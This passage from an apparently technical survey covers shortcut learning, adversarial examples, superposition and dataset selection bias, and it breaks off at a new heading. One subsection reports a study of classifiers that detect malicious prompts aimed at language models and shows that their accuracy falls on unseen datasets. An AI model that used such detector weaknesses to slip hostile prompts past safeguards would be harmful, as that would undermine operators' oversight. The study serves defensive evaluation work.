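A stronger bias towards coarse patterns raised accuracy on new images by one or two points but lowered it by about 15 points under PGD attacks. In a vision transformer, weakening the bias raised accuracy under PGD from 21.7% to 32.5% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points. The best setting also depended on the task. On photographs from wildlife cameras, slightly smoother activations raised the ResNet-50 version's score at familiar locations from 42.5 to 46.2 but left it about the same at new ones.

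The gains on new images are small enough that the random seed could account for part of them. The robust accuracies are also uncertain, because the attacks were probably far from the worst case. An attack called BIM, which works almost exactly like PGD, left the ResNet-50 version with 86% to 88% accuracy, while undefended networks usually fall close to 0% under a strong attack of this size. Smoother activations may also simply have given PGD more useful gradients. Still, the results are a reason not to use accuracy on new images as a substitute for a robustness test.

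### Reweighting groups and retraining the last layer

One common repair, group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), sorts the training examples into groups by class and cue, such as waterbirds on land. It raises a group's weight when that group's loss is high, so that training concentrates on the group with the highest loss. This fails if the network memorizes the small groups, because their training loss then falls to zero even though the network still mislabels new examples from those groups. Group DRO therefore needs strong weight decay or early stopping.

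Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer of a network, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. The method relies on the network having learned the better cue but given it too little weight. The evidence for this is mixed. Dragutinović and colleagues could read both the digit and the misleading pixel from the last hidden layer of their networks, whichever cue determined the label. But in the extreme case that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, training suppresses the better feature so strongly that the last layer has almost nothing to reweight.

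Delzer and Bender tested these repairs where data were scarce. They ran nine tests on five image collections, four of which had two versions. In eight of the tests, the networks had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. The uncorrected networks had excellent validation accuracy, the usual measure. In one collection, the task was to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut was the brightness of the background. Validation accuracy there was 97.5%, but accuracy on the worst group of new images was 1.8%.

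They also tried three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. RR-ClArC finds the direction in a layer's outputs that corresponds to the shortcut and penalizes sensitivity to it. P-ClArC removes that direction instead. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) alters each image until the network labels it differently, then asks a teacher whether the label should have changed. If not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. The table gives results in percent, averaged over the nine tests. Every method that needs group labels was given correct ones.

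| Method | Mean accuracy over groups | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65 | 22 |
| DFR | 69 | 36 |
| Group DRO | 71 | 48 |
| P-ClArC | 75 | 48 |
| RR-ClArC | 79 | 61 |
| CFKD | 84 | 63 |

All the methods helped on average, but none was dependable. On one version of a tissue-image dataset, CFKD left mean accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42% to 36%. CFKD's overall lead also needs some caution, because Bender had helped to develop it and its teacher in these tests was a network trained on data without the shortcut. The other methods had no such teacher, and in practice a human expert would have to be the teacher.

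The test put DFR at a disadvantage because its balanced set came from images the network had already trained on. The network usually labelled all 32 correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On images of ovarian follicles, with 93 examples per group and some errors left to correct, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48% to 71%, the best result of any method on that dataset.

Nearly all the methods had two practical problems. First, when a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing hyperparameters by that accuracy is largely guesswork. Second, someone has to supply the group labels. An automated method that clusters explanations of the network's decisions produced usable labels in only five of the nine tests, even after much manual work, and it did best when the shortcut was obvious and engineers needed it least.

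### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of the whole input given the label, and then chooses the label with the highest p(x | y)p(y). A network that recognizes water in the background of bird photos can already predict most training labels, but it has learned only a small part of p(x | y) because it must still model the bird. The generative loss therefore continues to provide a gradient for learning the bird's features, which are the better cue.

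For images, Li, Kumar and Pathak trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify an image, they added random noise, had the model remove it under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error averaged over several noise samples. For text, they trained a language model with the label at the start of each passage and chose the label that made the passage most probable. They used no group labels in training or in choosing settings. The table compares their results, in percent, with those of standard training. The harder test is the worst group in some collections and images from new places or times in others.

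| Task | Standard: ordinary test | Standard: harder test | Generative: ordinary test | Generative: harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair in portraits (CelebA) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 95.2 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| Land use in satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic online comments (CivilComments) | 90.6 | 53.3 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

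The generative classifiers did better on all five harder tests. The gain on Waterbirds is far too large to be explained by tuning, but some of the other gains are less clear. On CelebA, a version of DFR that balanced only the classes reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative classifier. On the comments, the generative classifier gained 8 points on the worst group but lost 11 on the ordinary test, a poor trade-off for many uses. The image classifiers also had different architectures, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

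Classification with a diffusion model is also slow, because every possible label takes several passes through the network. This is manageable with two classes but takes a lot of computation with a thousand. A classifier that learns every cue may still weight them badly. In the compression experiments, networks with enough data switched from a robust cue to one that predicted the training labels better. A generative classifier can do the same if an unreliable cue is more consistent than the robust one in its training set.

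## Whether the fragility comes from the data or from the learner

A shortcut fails when the background or the hospital changes. Other cues work as well on new images from the same source as on the training images, and fail only when an attacker alters them. A network may rely on such a cue because of the data, if no classifier can be as accurate without it, or because of the learner, if a more robust classifier was available but training did not find it.

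One way to make the question precise is to consider the Bayes-optimal classifier, which gives each input its most probable label under the true data distribution. No classifier is more accurate on ordinary inputs. If small changes to the input flip even this classifier's labels, any classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust, however good the training method. If the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust but a network trained on plenty of the same data is fragile, the fragility comes from the network's inductive bias.

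Both cases occur, even among tasks that are equally easy by ordinary standards. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) compares two tasks in which each input is a list of d numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one task, the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 1/2, and in the other, on whether the sum of the numbers exceeds d/2. The optimal classifier makes no errors on either task.

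Suppose that d is 3,072 and that an attacker may change each number by up to 8/255. When only the first number matters, the attacker succeeds if that number is within 8/255 of 1/2, which happens for about 6% of inputs. When the sum matters, it is typically about 16 away from d/2, and the attacker can shift it by about 96, so nearly every input is vulnerable.

Nobody knows the exact distribution of real photographs, so researchers can't run this test on them directly. They have had to argue from altered training sets and artificial images instead.

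### Training on patterns that people cannot see

The best-known case for blaming the data is by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

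and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed change δ:

E[ min_δ y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the input can make it unreliable. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to build a version of CIFAR-10 without non-robust features. They recorded how the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to each training image. For each response, they adjusted the pixels of another, randomly chosen training image until it produced the same response. They gave the adjusted image the label of the image whose response it matched. Any feature that the network ignored should therefore have come from the random image and been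 useless for predicting the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, on normal test images. The last two columns are for changes with limited total length, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training | Ordinary | Robust, limit 0.25 | Robust, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
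| Ordinary, "robust" set | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |

Ordinary training on adjusted images can thus produce a moderately robust classifier. But the adjusted images came from a network that had already gone through adversarial training, and the resulting classifier was much less robust than that network. Part of this gap reflects the difference between adjusted and natural images, since robust accuracy at the smaller limit was 62% on new images adjusted in the same way.

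The method also fails under stronger attacks. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel, which allows the total change to have a length of up to 1.7. Robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the "robust" set still contains non-robust features.

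In their second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead made only the non-robust features useful. For each training image, they chose a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class, and then labelled the image with that class. A picture of a cat still looked like a cat to a person, but its label might now be "deer".

In one version they chose the target class at random, and in the other they always used the next class in the list, so every label looked wrong. New networks trained on these sets labelled 63.3% and 43.7% of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On nine groups of ImageNet classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The 64.4% is only modestly above the roughly 58% that a classifier would score by always answering "dog", since dogs account for 118 of the 203 classes.

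The version with the fixed shift is more informative. A network that had learned from the visible objects would call a normal cat a deer. The trained network gave such shifted labels only 16.2% of the time, far less often than the correct ones. Using an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations reversed the result, with 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted ones.

These results show that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that also occur in natural images and predict their labels. Different networks can learn the same patterns, which helps explain transfer attacks. Among five architectures, those that learned best from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

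### Which attacks use these patterns

Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. They noted that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some from which a new network learns nothing useful. To measure how common such cases are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the attacked one only in their random seed. If an adversarial example also changes the average output of these four, it probably uses patterns in the data. If it doesn't, it exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

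When the allowed change was very small, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs. Above a certain size of change, most attacks used patterns in the data. Bugs were also easy to disturb, since about 86% of the examples designed not to transfer went back to their original label after random cropping, flipping, rotation and colour changes, whereas 95% of standard adversarial examples kept the false one. Bugs and attacks that use patterns in the data probably lie on a continuum. The method assumes that networks with different seeds learn nearly the same boundaries.

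The distinction affects which repairs work. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that seeks flat minima of the loss, protected networks mainly against bugs. Adversarial training protected against bugs and also made networks use more robust features, but it too failed once the allowed change to the input was large enough to alter those features.

Researchers also disagree about what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of a dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in general, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical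 images* (2026) extends the finding that useful non-robust features exist from everyday photographs to medical data.

### Fragile networks on data with a robust optimum

None of this shows whether the optimal classifier would be fragile. Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, answered that question for images from a distribution they had created and therefore knew exactly. They fitted a separate statistical model to each of two classes of real images, such as smiling and unsmiling faces. Each model was a mixture of many flat, low-dimensional clouds of points with a little noise around them. The new training and test images, drawn from these models, were blurry but realistic. The optimal classifier only had to compare an image's probability under the two models.

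Whether that classifier is robust depends on how the two classes vary. If the noise around every cloud is equally small and the clouds have matching spreads, the optimal boundary lies about halfway between them, so an attacker must cross half the distance between the closest clouds. If one class barely varies in some direction and the other varies a lot, the boundary lies very close to the first class.

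A one-dimensional case shows why. Two classes both have a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other has a standard deviation of 1. The optimal classifier chooses the narrow class only within about 0.03 of zero, where that class has the higher probability density. This rule is right almost 99% of the time, but a shift of about 0.03 moves a typical member of the narrow class out of that interval. Giving every input its most probable label does not create a wider safety margin.

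Richardson and Weiss proved that these results hold in any number of dimensions, so high dimension alone does not make the optimal classifier fragile. General proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable rely on further assumptions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) shows that these assumptions can fail when data concentrate in small regions. A later section on attackers discusses this.

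Convolutional networks trained on 15 datasets whose optimal classifier is robust, 12 of faces and three of handwritten digits, reached high accuracy but were fragile on all 15. Using more filters, more layers or up to a million training images made no significant difference. Adversarial training produced a robust network at only one of the settings tried, and that network was much less accurate than the optimal classifier.

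The researchers also tried support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the largest margin between the classes. A linear SVM can have only a flat boundary, while an RBF SVM compares inputs by distance and can have a curved one. The table gives the average length of the change needed to flip a correct label in the smiling task. Changes shorter than about 1.5 left the faces looking almost the same as the originals, while changes of around 3 made them look clearly different.

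| Classifier | Average change needed |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 3.14 |
| RBF SVM | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear SVM | 0.58 |

The linear SVM was also trained to maximize the margin, but it was the most fragile, so a large margin was not enough by itself. Its representational bias was wrong for these data because it could represent only linear boundaries, and the optimal boundary was curved. The convolutional network could have represented a boundary much closer to the optimal one, which suggests that its fragility came from procedural bias.

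The RBF SVM also resisted attack better on real faces and on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. But on the CIFAR-10 pairs its accuracy was on average 7% lower than the convolutional network's, so it may simply have traded accuracy for robustness. Its resistance is also less certain than the optimal classifier's, because it was measured with particular attacks rather than proved.

### Where the two findings conflict

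Useful non-robust features can exist even when the optimal classifier is robust. Suppose that images have 10,000 pixels, and that the two classes differ by 0.05 on average in every pixel, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.01. Any single pixel is enough to predict the label with 99.4% accuracy, but changing that pixel by about 0.025 typically flips the prediction. The optimal classifier uses all the pixels, and flipping its label typically takes a change of 2.5 in Euclidean distance. A network that relied on one pixel would therefore be accurate but a hundred times more fragile. Both the data and the learner would have contributed, because the data made the pixel predictive and the learner relied on it alone.

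Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case in an appendix, where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists but training with any standard loss leads to a fragile one. Their mislabelled images thus show that fragile cues are available and that networks learn them, but not whether a classifier must use those cues to be accurate. Richardson and Weiss answered that question for their artificial images.

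Richardson and Weiss's experiments contradict a stronger claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that vulnerability does not stem from a particular model class or training method. Robustness changed greatly with the learner while the images stayed the same, so the claim is false in general. The balance between data and learner is still unknown for photographs, because the experiments used artificial images designed to have a robust optimal classifier. The adversarially trained network in the first table shows that a fairly accurate and robust classifier of CIFAR-10 exists. It was about four points less accurate than the ordinary network, and nobody knows how much of that gap is unavoidable.

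Theory supports an explanation that involves both the data and the learner. In the cluster proofs described earlier, gradient descent reaches a fragile classifier even though a robust one fits the same data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses data in which the robust features are sparse and the non-robust ones dense. On such data, standard gradient descent mainly learns the non-robust features, and adversarial training strengthens the robust ones.

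A robust classifier may also be too hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes problems in which one exists and enough examples would identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Algorithms of this broad type use averages over the data instead of individual examples. A fragile classifier for the same problem can be easy to learn.

### Wrong labels

Incorrect training labels are a fault in the data, but how much damage they do depends on the learner. A network that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be easy to attack, as in the earlier example of tiny intervals on a number line.

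Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that this danger does not depend on the type of classifier if there is enough data. Take a region that contains a share c of all inputs, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. Suppose that a random share η of the training labels is wrong. If the number of training examples m satisfies

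m ≥ (8N / cη) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that interpolates the training set is vulnerable on at least a quarter of c. An attacker can make it mislabel that share of all inputs by moving them no further than ρ. The proof works because two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart. Once a well-populated ball contains a wrongly labelled example, every input in the ball is within reach of it.

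The theorem needs far too much data to explain what happens in practice. Paleka and Sanyal estimated that it would require about 10^784 examples for MNIST, while experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that no theorem covering every classifier and distribution could require much less data, since some classifiers can fit the wrong labels and stay robust even when the number of examples grows exponentially with dimension. The explanation must therefore involve inductive bias or special properties of the data.

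Paleka and Sanyal constructed an example of how inductive bias can make the problem worse. All the data lie on a line drawn across a plane. One family of classifiers fits a mislabelled point by changing its answer in a tiny interval around it, which endangers only the inputs right beside that point. The other family fits the point with a T-shaped region that is narrow where it meets the line but wide just above it. An attacker can push any input beneath the bar of the T upwards into the wrong region. Both families fit the same training set perfectly, but only the second is vulnerable over a large part of the line. The T is an illustration, not a measured shape, though the paper reports experiments in which neural networks behave somewhat like it.

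Human labelling mistakes reduce robustness less than random ones. Three people had labelled each CIFAR-10 image for an earlier study, and their majority vote was wrong for about 9% of the images. A network that fit these labels exactly was almost as robust as one trained on the correct labels, while a network that fit labels with the same rate of random errors was clearly more fragile. The human errors fell mostly on unusual images, which have fewer ordinary images nearby for an attacker to exploit.

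### The same pictures with different pixel values

Robustness also depends on what counts as a small change, and neither the task nor the learner determines that. Ding and colleagues altered images while keeping their content recognizable, then trained and tested new networks on the altered versions. On CIFAR-10 they increased saturation, which here means pushing each pixel value towards 0 or 1. On MNIST they made some versions by rounding every pixel to black or white and others by blurring the edges of the digits. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 0.3 on MNIST.

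| Images | Ordinary training: accuracy | Adversarial training: accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, moderate saturation | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, strong saturation | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| MNIST, black and white only | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, strongly blurred | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |

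Strong saturation raised robust accuracy by 36 points while lowering ordinary accuracy under standard training by only 2. Making the images brighter or darker also changed robust accuracy considerably. A robustness score measured on one collection of images may therefore be a poor guide to robustness on pictures taken with another camera or in different light.

Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for why saturating images affects robustness. The first is that saturated pixels lie near the ends of their range, which leaves an attacker less room to change them, but letting the attack go outside the range hardly changed the results. The second is that saturation moves the classes further apart. The distance between classes correlated with robustness, but versions of MNIST with equal distances still differed in robustness.

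These gains do not make saturation a good defence, because the attacks altered pictures that had already been saturated. If an attacker alters the original picture instead, saturation can magnify the change. At the strong setting, raising a mid-grey pixel from 124 to 132 on the 0-to-255 scale would change its saturated value from about 46 to about 211.

Similarly, in the mathematical model that Ilyas and colleagues analysed, a classifier is vulnerable when the rule limiting the attacker counts changes as small in the directions that matter most for telling the classes apart. In the 10,000-pixel example, the optimal classifier is robust if the rule limits the total length of the change, but it would be as fragile as a single pixel if the rule instead let the attacker change every pixel by 0.025.

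### Features that share directions inside the network

A newer hypothesis concerns how networks store what they have learned. If a layer outputs n numbers, it has room for only n features at right angles to one another. It can represent many more if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. Let feature i have strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1. When later layers read feature j, they get

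aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the other features and represents interference. On ordinary inputs few features are active at once, so interference stays small. An attacker can activate many together. If 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.025 raises the target's reading by 1, although no single feature has changed much.

Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between superposition and adversarial examples in 2022. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether one causes the other. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Making the features active less often led the networks to use more superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for one dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.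 They also tested the reverse and found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction in a real network, because they had no way to set the amount of superposition. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 on ImageNet using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to reconstruct a layer's output from a few active features. This reconstruction should be harder when there is more superposition. The autoencoders reconstructed layer outputs more accurately for the adversarially trained versions. In the network's last stage, adversarial examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images did.

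This evidence is indirect because adversarial training makes a network ignore some features, and a layer with fewer features should be easier to reconstruct whether or not interference caused the original fragility. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot measure how much superposition contributes to fragility in real networks, though they consider it a major factor.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They trained networks with a narrow layer that forced the classes to share directions, then calculated the best attack from the overlaps. PGD found attacks that closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the networks were linear and the predicted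 attack is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, which PGD roughly follows.

Their result on transfer is more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more similar. Correlations in the training data influenced these arrangements, so networks trained on similar data tended to share weaknesses. Vision transformers with an added narrow layer also showed the predicted pattern, although the researchers could not calculate the correct label after each change, as they could in the simple task.

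Superposition is therefore compatible with both earlier explanations. The data influence which features share directions, and the size of the network limits how many can have their own. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the results of Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled-image experiment, if the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. The experiment can't distinguish this from the original explanation, because both predict that a new network will learn something useful from the perturbations. The two explanations differ on what a network must give up to become robust. If superposition is the main cause, a network of a given size can become robust only by representing fewer features, even when the data contain no fragile cues.

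## How the choice of training data becomes a bias

Someone decides which examples go into a training set, and that decision can tie a cue to the label even if the two are unrelated everywhere else. Statisticians call this kind of distortion sample selection bias. Let s be 1 if a case ends up in the collection and 0 if it does not. The learner needs the distribution P(x, y) of inputs and labels, but its examples come from P(x, y | s = 1). Bayes' rule relates the two:

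P(x, y | s = 1) = P(x, y) · P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1).

If every case has the same chance of selection, the two distributions are equal. Otherwise, the damage depends on what influenced the selection. The table uses the four cases listed in *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022).

| Selection depends on | What stays correct in the training set | What it can distort |
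|---|---|---|
| Neither input nor label | Everything | Nothing, apart from chance |
| The input only | How likely each label is for a given input | How common each kind of input is |
| The label only | What each class looks like | How common each class is |
| Both | Nothing in general | Which cues predict the label |

The second and third cases are often harmless or easy to repair. If half the files in a malware collection are malicious but only one in a thousand is malicious in use, engineers who know the true rate can correct the classifier's probabilities. If selection depends only on the input, they can weight each example by P(s = 1)/P(s = 1 | x). *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) applies this correction to fair classification.

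That weight exists only if every kind of input had some chance of being selected. In the toy-block example, the collection contained only blue cubes and red spheres. Colour and shape are both visible, so the selection depended on the input alone, and the true rule is the same inside the collection as outside it. But no weighting can supply the missing red cubes, so the learner's inductive bias determines how it classifies them.

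In the fourth case, selection changes the relation between inputs and labels. With two classes,

odds of y = 1 in the training set = true odds × P(s = 1 | x, y = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y = 0).

Suppose half of all emails are spam, and half of each kind have a footer. Someone collecting training data keeps 90% of the spam with footers but only 10% of the other emails with footers. For emails without footers, they keep 10% of the spam and 90% of the rest. The true odds that an email with a footer is spam are 1 to 1, but in the collection they are 9 to 1. The footer would also look like a good cue on a held-out test set drawn from the same collection.

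*Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006) discusses a version of this problem in lending. A bank can observe repayment only among applicants it lends to. If loan officers turned away people who seemed unreliable in person, those who got loans despite weak applications will be safer borrowers than their forms suggest, and a classifier trained on the forms will underestimate the risk of weak applications. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2024) describes the same difficulty with patients who drop out of a study and so have no recorded outcome. Correcting for it requires additional data that explain who stayed, which hospitals may not have recorded.

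### When each class has its own source

In the extreme case, engineers take each class from a different source. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a study of COVID-19 patients in Lombardy, criticized earlier work for doing this. Most of the published classifiers had been trained using a public collection of X-rays of children aged 1 to 5 as the examples without COVID-19. If the COVID-19 images came from adults, a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults.

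A high test score can be misleading when the source of each example predicts its label. Suppose that all the malicious examples come from source A and all the benign ones from source B, in equal numbers, and that a classifier has learned only to recognize the source, with 96.6% accuracy. In five-fold cross-validation, engineers split the data at random into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. Source and label coincide in every part, so the classifier also labels 96.6% of the examples correctly as malicious or benign.

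Now test it on source C, where half the examples are malicious. The classifier calls some share r of them malicious because they resemble source A. If that resemblance has nothing to do with the label, r is the same for both classes, and the accuracy is

½r + ½(1 − r) = 50%.

As with the blue cubes and red spheres, more random splits of A and B would not reveal the problem.

### Holding out a whole dataset

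Fomin (2026) measured the effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using classifiers that flag malicious prompts, which are texts intended to make a language model act against its operator's rules. He combined 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. He merged two of the datasets for testing, leaving 17, of which six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones. A person could label about 90% of the prompts correctly by giving each one its dataset's more common label, without reading it.

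The main classifier was a logistic regression on the numbers that one layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B computes from a prompt. Fomin evaluated it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The classifier's AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation but 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, where each dataset in turn is held out for testing and the classifier is trained on the rest. It therefore ranked 8.8% of positive-negative pairs wrongly instead of 0.4%. With three other language models, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

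Six of the datasets came with their own test sets, so the table compares accuracy, in percent, by dataset. The two tests used different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Other prompts from the dataset in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 |
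| Enron emails | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 |

Single-class datasets cannot fully explain the drops, because the largest was on Jayavibhav, which is evenly mixed. Across five mixed datasets, the average gap was 12.5 points. Some of this gap may reflect labeling differences that no classifier could predict, since the people who built one dataset may have called a prompt malicious that others would have called benign.

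To look for shortcuts, Fomin split the layer's output into separate features with a sparse autoencoder and trained another classifier on them. A feature's retention is the smallest value of w₋ᵢ/w over all the datasets, where w is its weight in the full classifier and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A feature counts as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, meaning that it loses more than half its weight when some single dataset is missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts, and with the language model Gemma-3-27B the share was 44%. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, it is 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

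Switching off the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

He also tried seven standard repairs. These included reweighting examples (similar to the group reweighting used against shortcuts in photographs), balancing the classes, and training a representation that makes it hard to tell which dataset an example came from. The repairs changed the overall result by −1.75 to +0.7 points. He did not tune them exhaustively, so better settings may exist.

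The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the layer's output that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34.4 on another, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore also helps to identify malicious prompts, as would be expected if different datasets contain different kinds of malicious prompt. This means that engineers can't remove everything that identifies the dataset without also losing information that helps the classifier detect malicious prompts.

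Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation will give results that are too optimistic if several datasets share a collection method, because holding out one still leaves similar ones in training. It also requires a separate training run for each dataset, which takes little compute for logistic regression but a lot for a large network.

### Naming an image's dataset

The 96.6% in the calculation above is the measured accuracy of a classifier that Fomin trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from.

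Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, introduced this test for photographs. They took 1,000 images from each of 12 collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Differences in subject explained part of this, since some collections had more city streets and others had more landscapes. But when they cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier could still tell five collections apart with 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had more side views, and another had many racing cars.

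They also trained car classifiers on six collections and tested each on all six. The average score was 53.4 on the collection used for training and 27.5 on the others. Such drops partly reflect how hard each test is. Person classifiers trained on ImageNet or PASCAL scored higher on the other collections than on their own, because some of the others were very easy.

Torralba and Efros named four likely causes of dataset bias. Collectors choose certain kinds of image, photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways, and labellers disagree about categories. The fourth is the choice of negative examples, which they thought received the least attention. A car classifier learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and no collection can represent everything that isn't a car. When they tested object detectors against negatives from all six collections, performance fell by about 20%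 for three popular ones.

These differences remain in larger collections from the web. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of them, YFCC, CC and DataComp, using a million training images from each. A modern network identified the right collection for 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4%, even with unlimited time to browse labelled examples. When Liu and He split one collection at random into three, accuracy on new images stayed at chance, which shows that the network's higher accuracy came from real differences between the collections.

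It is less clear what those differences are. Liu and He argued that they go beyond technical traces, because accuracy stayed high after they blurred the images, added noise or altered the colours. Yet a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4% accuracy, which would be surprising if the task required an understanding of content.

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute most of the effect to image size. Typical image size differs between the collections, and shrinking every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces that depend on its original size. The researchers fed meaningless computer-generated textures to networks trained on the three collections, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-by-100-pixel textures to DataComp, where that size is common. Networks trained only on the difference between each image and a shrunken and re-enlarged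 copy identified the collection with 88% to 89% accuracy, slightly better than networks trained on the images themselves.

Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by content, using a pretrained network and no collection labels. The groups matched the collections for only 47% of images. The researchers conclude that the collections barely differ in content, which probably goes too far. Clustering finds the largest differences among images, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss small but consistent differences between collections. A linear classifier on the same network's output reached 67%. Accuracy also stayed around 70% when the researchers disrupted the size traces by shrinking each image to 112 pixels a side and enlarging it again.

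Traces from either content or file handling can become a shortcut if they coincide with the label, so their source matters little for a classifier's reliability.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

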